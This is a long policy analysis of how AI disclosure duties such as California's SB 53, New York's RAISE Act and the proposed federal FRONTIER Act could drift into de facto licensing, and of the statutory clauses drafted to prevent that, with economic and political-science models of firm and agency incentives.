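# Statutory guardrails that keep AI disclosure duties from becoming de facto licensing

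## Disclosure duties, licences and the limits drafted to keep them apart

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish information or file it with a public authority, without needing anyone's consent to carry on. A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. In practice, a firm that must give its plans to an agency may start to wait for a sign that the agency is satisfied, and the agency may come to expect the wait. *De facto licensing* means that firms wait for official consent although no law requires it.

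The distinction between disclosure duties and licences began to matter in practice for AI in 2025 and 2026. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level, and laws often define it by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York and Illinois have close counterparts to SB 53, and bills in Congress would add federal duties. Drafters of such laws have a set of standard clauses meant to keep a duty to inform the government from becoming a duty to get its permission.

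### The ladder from publication to approval

Several arrangements lie between plain publication and a full licence. They differ in how much say the government has over a release.

1. *Publication.* The developer makes information public and no official reviews it first. SB 53's transparency reports work this way. So does the British register of algorithms in government use: Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, found that departments write their own entries and can deploy a tool even if they never register it.
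2. *Filing.* The developer sends information to an authority and carries on. Under SB 53, as Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* explains, developers report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within a day if the danger is imminent.
3. *Filing with a waiting period.* The developer may not proceed for a fixed time after filing, and may then proceed whatever the authority thinks. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something close to this: a mandatory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, on a statutory deadline. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI ran late.
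4. *Power to object.* The developer may proceed unless the government steps in. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).
5. *Required approval.* Nothing happens until the government agrees. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation, and would apply it to training a model, releasing its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and opening online access to it. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes near it: Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would make deployment conditional on compliance with a federal testing programme.

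Understaffing at an agency has opposite effects under a waiting period and under required approval. A developer subject to a waiting period may proceed if the agency has not responded by the deadline, whereas a developer that needs approval must wait until the agency responds. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's plan written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the proposed gate would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If approval were compulsory, the same staff shortage would delay every model awaiting review.

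### How a filing duty climbs

China is the clearest AI case of a filing that came to work as a licence. A 2022 rule told providers of recommendation algorithms to file details within ten working days of providing the service, which suggests a record made after launch. The 2023 measures on generative AI referred back to the same procedure. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which drew on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers from April to June 2024, found that a separate review before launch had developed alongside the filing. Companies gave officials test accounts for public-facing generative models before launch, and might retune a model several times until the Cyberspace Administration of China was satisfied. One lawyer said that it is not really possible to fail, because a company adjusts its model and tries again, in some cases for a long time.

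Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this licensing. Bit Wise quotes Matt Sheehan as writing that regulators made registration resemble licensing by withholding their acceptance, and Angela Huyue Zhang as citing lawyers who saw many firms merely registering their security assessments. They may disagree partly because there were two tracks, and the older one, algorithm filing, remained largely a formality. By 2026 Pi and colleagues classed the system as pre-market approval, and noted that the consultations and testing for large models had no explicit legal basis. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, has used the episode to warn against pre-release vetting in Washington. The episode proves that registration can become licensing, but it is weaker evidence of how likely this is elsewhere, because the Chinese authorities had a strong motive of their own, which was to control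 political content.

A disclosure regime can become a licensing regime by five routes, the most overt of which is amendment. A legislature that wants to require approval can write it into the law, and no clause can prevent this, since the same legislature can repeal the clause. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* welcomes the absence of pre-approval in SB 53 but warns that legislators may turn to stricter measures if the filings become routine checklists. The year before SB 53, they passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the deployment of models that failed defined safety tests, but Newsom vetoed it.

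An agency can also add conditions by rule. The duty is still to file, but a filing must meet more requirements to count as complete. In China, a 2025 national standard is now the benchmark for registering large models, and it adds training-data audits and output monitoring.

An official who has no power to refuse a release can still delay it by asking more questions, or informally suggest that a smaller launch would be wiser. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested the limit.

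Officials may instead use a different legal power. Two weeks before that launch, the Commerce Department had applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, making them unavailable to the public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this implicitly threatened every other developer and turned a review scheme, which an executive order had set up as voluntary that same month, into licensing. The White House rejects that description. An official told CNBC, for its report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House does not grant approvals for private companies' releases. The general concern remains whichever account is right. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) writes for the libertarian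 Cato Institute that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

Finally, a disclosure duty can become a de facto licence if private parties and public purchasers treat a filing as a seal of approval. Pi and colleagues report that some Chinese app stores now require a registration number before they list an app, and that the city of Shenzhen pays subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm. Insurers would add to this pressure if they refused to cover unregistered models. In the United States, the largest such purchaser may be the government. OpenAI wants federal agencies to refuse frontier systems that have not had a recognised evaluation. Under that rule, a developer could lawfully skip the evaluation and still lose its government contracts. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that many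 developers already sell a lot to the government.

### Six drafting tools

A *non-approval clause* states that neither a filing nor an agency's silence about it is approval. It is meant to keep customers and insurers from reading a filing as an endorsement. It often appears with a *construction clause*, which states how a law should not be interpreted and usually begins "nothing in this section shall be construed". This second clause is meant to keep officials from inferring a licensing power that the law does not state. The June 2026 order has a construction clause, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) quotes as ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

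A *narrow grant of authority* gives an agency only the powers it lists, so that officials have less to bargain with when they make informal requests. Anthropic (2026), in its proposal for a federal law, suggests letting an agency act only on listed violations, never on its own assessment of risk. An *exclusivity clause* makes one procedure the only lawful way for government to take a given kind of action, and is the most direct safeguard against officials switching to a different legal power. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. The clause apparently would not cover an official who cited another ground, such as export policy.

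*Rulemaking limits* restrict the subjects on which an agency may write binding rules, or the procedure for writing them, and so stop it from adding conditions by rule. The FRONTIER Act would grant narrow rulemaking powers and require notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a draft and takes objections before the rule takes effect. But one of the permitted subjects is the minimum content of developers' safety frameworks, which could include many conditions.

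*Confidentiality rules* restrict who may see a filing. Anthropic would exempt incident reports from public-records laws, and the June 2026 order attaches confidentiality and nondisclosure protections to the government's access to models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A related *use restriction* limits what an authority may do with information it has received, for instance by barring its use in enforcement. This keeps a safety filing from being used for action under a different legal power. Secrecy about the scheme itself, however, can hide informal pressure. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that the administration had still not published its voluntary framework, which left outsiders unsure even which models it covers.

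A *sunset* is a date on which a law or power lapses unless the legislature renews it. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would end CAISI's authorities three years after enactment, ArcaMax reports. Sunsets counter gradual expansion by an agency, because the rules and habits it has built up lose their legal basis unless legislators vote to keep them. They do not stop legislators from amending the law, and the renewal vote is a convenient time to do so.

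*Threshold procedures* determine who may change a coverage threshold, which is the level of computing power, revenue, spending or deal size above which a duty applies. They are meant to stop an agency from extending the duty to smaller developers by its own rule. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes each year and the legislature decides. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise the thresholds by rule but not lower them. Anthropic expects that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and if it does, the official could not lower a computing threshold to match.

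### What it means for a limit to hold up

One can test such a limit by asking whether the text survived unamended, whether courts gave it effect when someone relied on it, and whether firms could in practice proceed without the agency's consent.

A limit's legal status often doesn't show whether developers are free to release a model. In 2024, China's ten-day filing rule was still on the books, but companies with public chatbots were waiting for officials to finish testing. A court can also uphold a limit without helping a developer. The construction clause in the June 2026 order refers to "this section", so a judge could apply it fully and still uphold an export control that rests on another statute. A lack of rulings on a clause may be a mild sign of success if no agency has tested it, but it could equally mean that firms under pressure preferred not to sue an agency they would have to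 deal with again. A legislature may also rewrite a limit, for example by changing a filing deadline, without affecting anyone's freedom to release a model.

The evidence also differs in quality. Anyone can check whether a text has changed, but it is much harder to establish whether firms were free to proceed. A company may postpone a launch because its testing is unfinished or it is short of computing power, and outsiders see only the delay. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6 is unusual in giving the government's request as the reason. Still, de facto licensing is defined by what firms do, so the practical test should count most where the three tests disagree.

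A limit that holds up is not necessarily a good one, and people who want approval powers see the six tools as defects. Mark and Scher observe that governments usually regulate after a catastrophe, as when a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon led to the Federal Aviation Administration. They doubt that a society could recover in the same way from a misaligned AI system more capable than people, and they would allow release only once the government can assure the public that a model is safe. Stanford Law School's critic of SB 53 objects that developers need only describe their precautions, not prove that they work, and that a developer may deploy a model that fails its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that government should have legal power to block or deter dangerous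 deployments.

Some of the opposition to approval comes from fear of how officials would use the power. The James Madison Institute warns that a government able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. Another part comes from doubt that officials could judge well. Khan notes that the field has no agreed way to measure loss of control, one of the main dangers an approver would look for. That seems a real obstacle to approval today, but it also makes developers' disclosures about loss of control less useful.

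Some opponents of de facto licensing are open to a government power over releases. The Center for American Progress condemns the 2026 federal scheme, but the same article says Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter unsafe models and proposes, as one safeguard, that the agency would have to sue the developer and persuade a court.

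## Theory: why a company may wait for permission it does not legally need

A developer that can legally release a model today can still have a commercial reason to wait until officials seem satisfied. Waiting means losing sales, but if the developer releases the model immediately, the government may restrict it later, when customers already depend on it.

### The firm's choice

Let *p* be the chance of a later government order against the model, *L* the loss from that order, *c* the cost of a day's delay and *d* the number of days the firm would have to wait. Assume for now that waiting removes the risk altogether. A firm that wants to keep its expected losses low will wait if

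*p* × *L* > *c* × *d*

In an invented example, a developer loses 1 unit for each day of delay, so it would lose 30 from a 30-day wait and 168 from an order. If it puts the chance of an order (*p*) at 0.2, its expected loss from releasing is 33.6, so it waits. At 0.05, the expected loss is only 8.4, so it releases. The developer waits if its estimate of *p* is above about 0.18, and a phone call from an official or an order against a competitor might raise the estimate past that point without any change in the law. The 18-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models in 2026, for example, gave other developers a reason to raise their estimates of both *p* and the loss from an order (*L*).

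The calculation assumes the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. Baker and Raskolnikov show in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that such a firm is indifferent to extra uncertainty about the size of a sanction. A start-up that a single order could bankrupt would probably care about that uncertainty and wait at a lower *p*.

Waiting may also fail to remove the risk. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, tried to calm American fears about its links to China by moving US users' data to Oracle servers in the United States, but Congress still passed a law against the company in April 2024 (Álvarez Ugarte 2026, *Ruling by bullying*). If waiting only lowers the chance of an order from *p* to *q*, the firm should wait when (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c* × *d*. In the example, a wait that cuts the chance from 0.2 to 0.05 saves 25.2 units and costs 30, so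 the developer releases without waiting. An official who cannot promise to leave a firm alone therefore gives it less reason to wait.

Governments can make waiting more attractive without threatening anyone. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that under the June 2026 executive order the government helps to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model, which makes taking part a competitive asset. The government also keeps its benchmark secret, so a developer must ask to learn whether the order covers its model. Reddy acknowledges that a developer could decline to take part if it bets that the government will not escalate (a low *p*, in the terms used here).

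### What the drafting tools change

Some of the six tools, and the clauses that go with them, alter this calculation and others leave it as it was.

| Tool | Effect on the firm's calculation |
|---|---|
| Non-approval and construction clauses | None |
| Narrow grant of authority | Lowers *p* for orders under the disclosure law itself |
| Exclusivity clause | Lowers *p* for orders under other laws, as far as its wording reaches |
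| Rulemaking limits | Stop *p* and *d* from growing through new conditions |
| Confidentiality rules | None directly |
| Use restriction | Lowers *p*, because officials cannot base an order on the filing |
| Sunset | Lowers *p* only for the period after the power lapses |
| Threshold procedures | None for a firm already covered; they keep smaller firms out |

A firm's lawyers already know that an agency's silence is not consent, so a non-approval clause gives them no new information. As a reminder that silence gives no protection, the clause could slightly weaken the case for waiting. But a firm that has kept officials happy is probably less likely to face an order, with or without the clause.

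How much more an exclusivity clause reduces the expected loss than a narrow grant does depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose that of the 0.2 chance of an order, 0.02 comes from the disclosure law and 0.18 from other powers such as export controls. If the legislature strips the disclosure agency of every power to restrict a model, the expected loss is still 30.24 and the developer still waits. An exclusivity clause that blocked the other powers would cut the expected loss to 3.36.

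Two kinds of time limit have opposite effects on waiting. A cap on how long an order may last lowers *L*. If the loss of 168 came from 21 days of restriction at 8 units a day, a 14-day cap would cut it to 112, and at *p* = 0.2 the developer would release without waiting. A cap on how long officials may take to review a model lowers *d*, which reduces the loss from waiting. The developer that ignored a 30-day review at *p* = 0.05 would wait for a 7-day one, since waiting would lose it 7 units, less than the expected loss of 8.4 from releasing early. A short review deadline may therefore lead more firms to wait, though each would wait for less time.

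Some evidence on disclaimers comes from agency guidance, the documents in which American agencies explain how they read the law. Guidance must be legally non-binding, but firms often complain that it binds them in practice. Parrillo interviewed 135 people to study this tension in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*. In a response, *A "Worm's Eye" View of the Practical Effect of Guidance*, Chen observes that compliance was weaker where firms had weaker incentives to follow the guidance, as the inequality predicts. Chen also gives the counterexample of schools, which complied robustly with federal guidance on language and sexual harassment even though the office that issued it did not litigate. Some organisations evidently follow official advice for reasons largely unrelated to expected penalties.

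### The agency's choice

Officials have their own reasons to want a firm to wait. If a model causes harm after an agency has seen its safety file and not objected, the harm is visible and the public can blame the agency. The harm from a needless delay is spread over many users, most of whom never learn what they missed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a critical account of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quotes a former reviewer whose supervisor agreed that a drug was safe and effective but would not sign the approval. The supervisor said a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

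The political scientist Daniel Carpenter built a mathematical model of approval around this concern for reputation in *Protection without Capture* (2004). In the model, an agency watches test results arrive over time. The harm it has observed by time *t* is *X(t) = μt + σz(t)*, where *μ* is the product's true danger, *z(t)* is random noise and *σ* is the strength of the noise. At first the agency cannot tell whether bad results reflect a dangerous product or chance. Waiting helps, but the agency learns less from each extra week. Because an approval is hard to reverse, the agency approves only when the benefits seem to exceed both the danger and the value of what it could learn by waiting.

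Unlike the agency Carpenter describes, an agency that only receives filings has no approval to withhold. But each filing gives it knowledge that it could later be blamed for not acting on. A disclosure duty may therefore make the agency want delay, a wish that the duty's drafters then try to restrain. The wish should be strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall copies of the weights, whereas it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

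The model also implies that delay burdens some companies more than others. Even a neutral regulator decides faster about companies it knows well, including some with below-average safety reputations. A large company can also withstand a delay that would cripple a start-up. De facto licensing could therefore be a nuisance to the biggest AI developers but a serious barrier to new ones.

Concern for its reputation can also push an agency to act quickly. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that investors, analysts and patient groups all criticise the FDA when it misses a deadline. Congress set deadlines for drug reviews in 1992. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals then bunched just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved at the last moment had more safety problems later,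 including withdrawals and severe warnings. The data are observational, but they suggest that a deadline can speed up an agency's decisions while making them somewhat worse.

The economist Clare Leaver has argued that officials who worry about their careers are too lenient, because firms complain loudly about tough decisions and keep quiet about generous ones. According to the Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture*, Leaver tested this on American electricity regulators, using shorter terms of office as a proxy for greater worry about reputation. In states that shortened the terms, regulators formally reviewed the rates of about 64 percent of utilities in 1982 but only about 5 percent in 1990. In states that kept long terms, the figure dropped from 57 to 25 percent. The result is not conclusive, because new regulators may simply have needed time to learn the job.

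An AI agency will probably side with whoever complains loudest, which is likely to be developers before an accident and everyone else after one.

### How legislatures try to keep control

The standard theory of how legislatures control agencies dates from a 1987 paper by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast. They argued that administrative procedures let politicians steer an agency without having to watch it. Their 1989 sequel, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explained why Congress cannot rely on correcting an agency after it strays.

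In a hypothetical example, AI policy runs on a scale from 0 (no review) to 10 (approval required for every release). The House wants 2, the Senate 4 and the President 8, and they agree on a disclosure law at 3. The agency then pressures developers until practice reaches 7. Both chambers would vote to return to 3, but the President prefers 7 and vetoes the bill. Practice stays at 7 unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto. Barring an override, legislation will not reverse an agency's move if the House, the Senate or the President prefers the new position to the old one.

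The remedy is to constrain the agency before it acts. Congress can give exact instructions, as in a narrow grant of authority. Where it cannot foresee the details, it can require notice and comment, which gives affected groups time to alert their representatives before the policy changes. It can also assign the burden of proof. McCubbins and colleagues contrast drugs, which a maker must prove safe before sale, with chemicals, which the government could block only by proving them dangerous. A licence and a disclosure duty differ in much the same way. Congress can also set a sunset date, after which the power lapses and a veto cannot preserve it.

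They add in a footnote that the President can dismiss agency heads and issue executive orders without either chamber's agreement. This may matter more for AI than the main argument, because procedures that bind an agency's rulemaking do not stop a President who acts through other powers.

The theory has a mixed record. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested it on a reform of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. During notice and comment, the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose from the new fees than to those Congress had meant to benefit. Wiseman and Wright (2019) contend that procedures are no longer enough to control agencies because of two Supreme Court rulings from the 1980s. One of them, *Chevron*, required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled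 *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in 2024, which removes part of their objection and should make narrow grants of authority more valuable. According to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, an attempt by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to expand its jurisdiction would now probably fail in court.

### Regulation by threat

Procedural controls apply to rules and formal decisions, but an official who wants a company to change course can avoid both by issuing a warning. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends this practice for rapidly changing industries. He argues that an early binding rule would fix poor guesses in law for years, while doing nothing would leave the public without a voice as the industry takes shape. A warning is quick, and the agency can withdraw it if the facts turn out differently. Frontier AI very closely fits Wu's description of a suitable industry.

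Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replies that an agency short of facts can open an inquiry, and that warnings which change behaviour impose burdens, as any rule does. Brito also criticises one of Wu's examples. In 2004 the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users, though no rule required them to. The agency then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and within a month the company had promised to stop and paid $15,000. In 2010, five years after Madison River gave in, a federal appeals court held that the FCC had no jurisdiction to enforce a similar policy against Comcast, a much larger company.

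A company often cannot get a court to review a warning. Brito writes that the FDA has defended its warning letters by arguing that there is no final decision for a judge to review. In some cases the agency has also advised government buyers not to deal with the recipient until the matter is settled. That raises *L* through purchasing, a power separate from the one the letter cites. *Governance by the Backdoor* argues more generally that FDA threats and offers win "voluntary" compliance at the expense of procedural safeguards, even where the agency could have imposed the same demand formally.

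Brito notes that Wu treats threats as presumptively abusive when they are meant to avoid explicit limits that Congress has placed on an agency's power. A clause that denies an agency any licensing power is such a limit, so even Wu's defence of threats, the leading one, would not cover an official who used them to get around it.

Secrecy makes such limits hard to police. Álvarez Ugarte coded 92 events from 2021 in a district court's account of how the Biden administration pressed social media companies over content. Emails, calls or meetings out of public view made up 67 of them, and public statements made up 23. Critics dispute the court's reading of the facts, and the Supreme Court found the record lacking, but the count still gives a sense of how little outsiders see. Legislators who rely on affected groups to complain will hear nothing if the affected company prefers to stay quiet.

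### Predictions

If these theories are right, the records of older filing regimes should show several patterns.

- Firms should proceed without consent where the agency has little other hold over them, whether or not the statute has a non-approval clause. Where officials control something else that the firms need, such clauses should not stop them from waiting.
- Narrowing the disclosure agency's own powers should help less than limiting what the rest of the government may do to the same product.
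- Limits on the length of an order should reduce waiting. Deadlines for review should make it shorter and perhaps more common.
- A rule against using filings in enforcement should do more for a firm's freedom than a rule that only keeps them secret.

The first prediction is hard to test because a legislature that disclaims licensing has probably also given the agency few powers. Firms may therefore proceed freely under a non-approval clause even if the clause has no effect.

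A rival account holds that this drafting matters only until a serious accident, after which voters demand control and the politicians who once insisted on limits no longer want them. On the invented scale, the House and Senate also move to 8, and nobody is left to defend 3. Carpenter cites the view that thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, played a crucial part in Congress's decision to give the FDA wider discretion in 1962. The FDA had declined to approve the drug, which largely kept the disaster out of the American market, but its powers still grew. An AI accident abroad might likewise lead Congress to give a regulator more power.

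The two accounts differ in when they predict limits will fail. If political demand alone determines whether limits last, all kinds should fail together soon after accidents and hold between them. If incentives also matter, weak limits should fail even in years without accidents, and a few strong ones should hold after a disaster.

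## Statutory text: the limits written into AI disclosure laws and bills

Officials can keep a developer waiting only if they control something it needs. California's law gives them almost nothing to withhold. The federal bills of 2026 add registration, licensed auditors and emergency orders, and officials could use each of these to pressure developers.

### The state laws

SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release from the office of the law's sponsor, Sen. Scott Wiener, summarizes it as public safety protocols, reports of the most critical incidents and protection for whistleblowers. A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new model before or at release. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, roughly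 every three months, a summary of the risks from models the developer uses internally. These filings are exempt from California's public-records law.

The office cannot refuse a filing or order a developer to stop. Its rulemaking power mostly lets it accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own. Only the legislature can change the definitions, and the duties have no expiration date. If a developer breaks the law, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

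SB 53 lacks two provisions that were in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have let a state agency change by regulation which models were covered.

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. Developers will report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office can write rules.

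Under the amended act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company and its owners, so it gives officials no safety question to decide. But the department routinely licenses banks, insurers and virtual-currency firms, and its staff may be inclined to treat a filing as an application. The act takes effect in January 2027, so it is too early to know how they will handle filings.

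The office of Rep. Trahan lists Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as one of the closely related state laws that the FRONTIER Act's limits on state regulation are aimed at.

### A federal duty to publish

The most restrained federal text is a model statute by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the White House on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require any developer spending at least $1 billion on AI research over 36 months to publish a safety framework, including the conditions under which it would stop training or deployment. Developers with 25 million monthly users whose products minors might use would also have to publish a specification of how their models should behave. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would enforce both duties but could write only "narrowly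 tailored" rules. For example, it could say how to count monthly users, but the draft gives it no power to change the thresholds.

Under the draft, a company that is covered from the start and launches a model in the first 180 days would have 120 days after the launch to publish its required disclosures.

Ball's sunset applies only to a ban on new state laws in several areas, including disclosure mandates for developers. After three years the states could legislate again, but developers' federal duties would continue indefinitely.

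The confidentiality section is also weaker than it appears. Agencies could use a company's secret information "solely for law enforcement, regulatory, or national security purposes" and share it with other agencies for those purposes, but a use restriction is normally meant to rule out some of those uses.

Ball's draft leaves all other federal powers intact. In the theory section's hypothetical example, a developer faced a 0.02 chance of an order under the disclosure law and a 0.18 chance of one under other powers. The draft would remove most of the 0.02 chance but wouldn't reduce the 0.18 chance. This omission may have seemed minor in 2025, before the government applied export controls to two American models.

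### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, combined transparency duties with independent verification and whistleblower protections. The draft would have ended CAISI's authorities after three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the same term for the draft's override of state law.

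Over the next seven weeks the sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, reworked the draft's Commerce Department provisions. According to their release, carried by Capitol Releases, they narrowed the preemption and sharpened the auditing and reporting provisions. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the deadline for incident reports fell from 15 days to 72 hours.

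The resulting bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drops both three-year limits, so the regulator's powers have no end date and the preemption is permanent. The bill also has no non-approval clause. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it went to committee on 23 July with six sponsors, three from each party. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws.

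The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill concentrates oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models. The bill sets three tiers of duties, and a company in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model before or at release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
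| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; summarise risks from internal use every three months; register |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by a federally licensed auditor |

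A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its model.

None of these duties requires a developer to ask permission to release a model. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive the filings but could not veto a release.

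### Rulemaking and thresholds

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors call the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority narrow, and in one sense it is. Section 3 lists the subjects the rules may cover and grants no general power to make rules for carrying out the Act. Every rule must go through notice and comment.

But some of the listed subjects are broad. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review them at least once a year and update them as "necessary or appropriate". Each framework must cover, among other things, how the developer decides whether to deploy a model, so an Under Secretary might require every framework to forbid deployment until the model passed a particular test. Because large developers must follow their own frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million a day, such a rule would create a binding federal safety standard, even though no official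 would approve a model.

A developer could challenge such a rule in court. The sponsors' summary says frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but section 4, which contains the duty and the penalty, sets out its own list and does not mention the regulations. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves which reading is better.

The Under Secretary could also lengthen the filings, because incident reports and the reports that very large developers submit after an assessment must include any additional information the regulations require. Algorithm registration in China became more demanding through this kind of growth, though the American agency would have to publish each addition in draft and take comments on it.

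*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the Under Secretary's position is established only by one line in the bill's definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and the bill's only fees are for the register of developers. A late or understaffed office would not delay releases, because none requires a response from the office, but it could delay the assessments of very large developers. Those assessments begin only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an auditor who has capacity for a client.

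Under Section 3(f), the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. Any increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The criteria fit this power badly. The thresholds are supposed to capture developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But those advances are usually a reason to lower a computing threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do.

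The clause does protect strongly against an agency that wants to extend its reach, though, because the Under Secretary would need Congress to change the law before regulating a developer below the thresholds. A bill published in July by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and define a frontier model by whether it performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security or public health or safety. That definition would stay current longer than a number, but it leaves much more room for argument about who is covered.

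### Registration as a condition of operating

Section 4(k) of the FRONTIER Act has the form of a licensing law. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee.

The statement gives only the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three points of contact, which is much less than that wording suggests. It includes nothing about any model, so officials would have no safety information to judge, and the section does not mention a power to reject it. The developer renews it every year, or sooner if a model changes hands or the details change materially.

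The $10,000-a-day penalty for operating without a statement is also small for companies of this size. A developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months, or about $913,000 a day, so the penalty would add roughly 1 percent to its AI spending. An injunction could matter more. A general clause in section 4 lets the Attorney General seek one to enforce the section, and a judge might order an unregistered company to file or, at worst, to stop operating until it did.

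The section becomes risky if an official decides that a statement is incomplete. The Under Secretary prescribes the statement's form and sets the fee, but the bill does not say when a statement counts as filed. Chinese regulators made registration resemble a licence by withholding acceptance, and an American official could try the same. The official would have fewer grounds for delay, since a list of owners and addresses gives little reason for months of questions, and a developer could sue. Congress could still remove the doubt by adding that a statement takes effect when the agency receives it.

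The Under Secretary must publish a register of the developers that have filed, which creates a separate problem because customers or insurers may treat a listing as a sign of safety. A non-approval clause is designed for this situation. New York's act has the same kind of filing condition, so the first evidence of how one works in practice will probably come from New York.

### Auditors who can lose their licence

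The FRONTIER Act does license one group, the independent verification organisations that would assess very large developers. They would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisations would therefore have to make a social judgment as well as a technical one.

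The auditor reports at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the auditor has 7 more days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The opinion goes to the Under Secretary. No clause makes a release depend on a favourable opinion or expressly requires the developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations.

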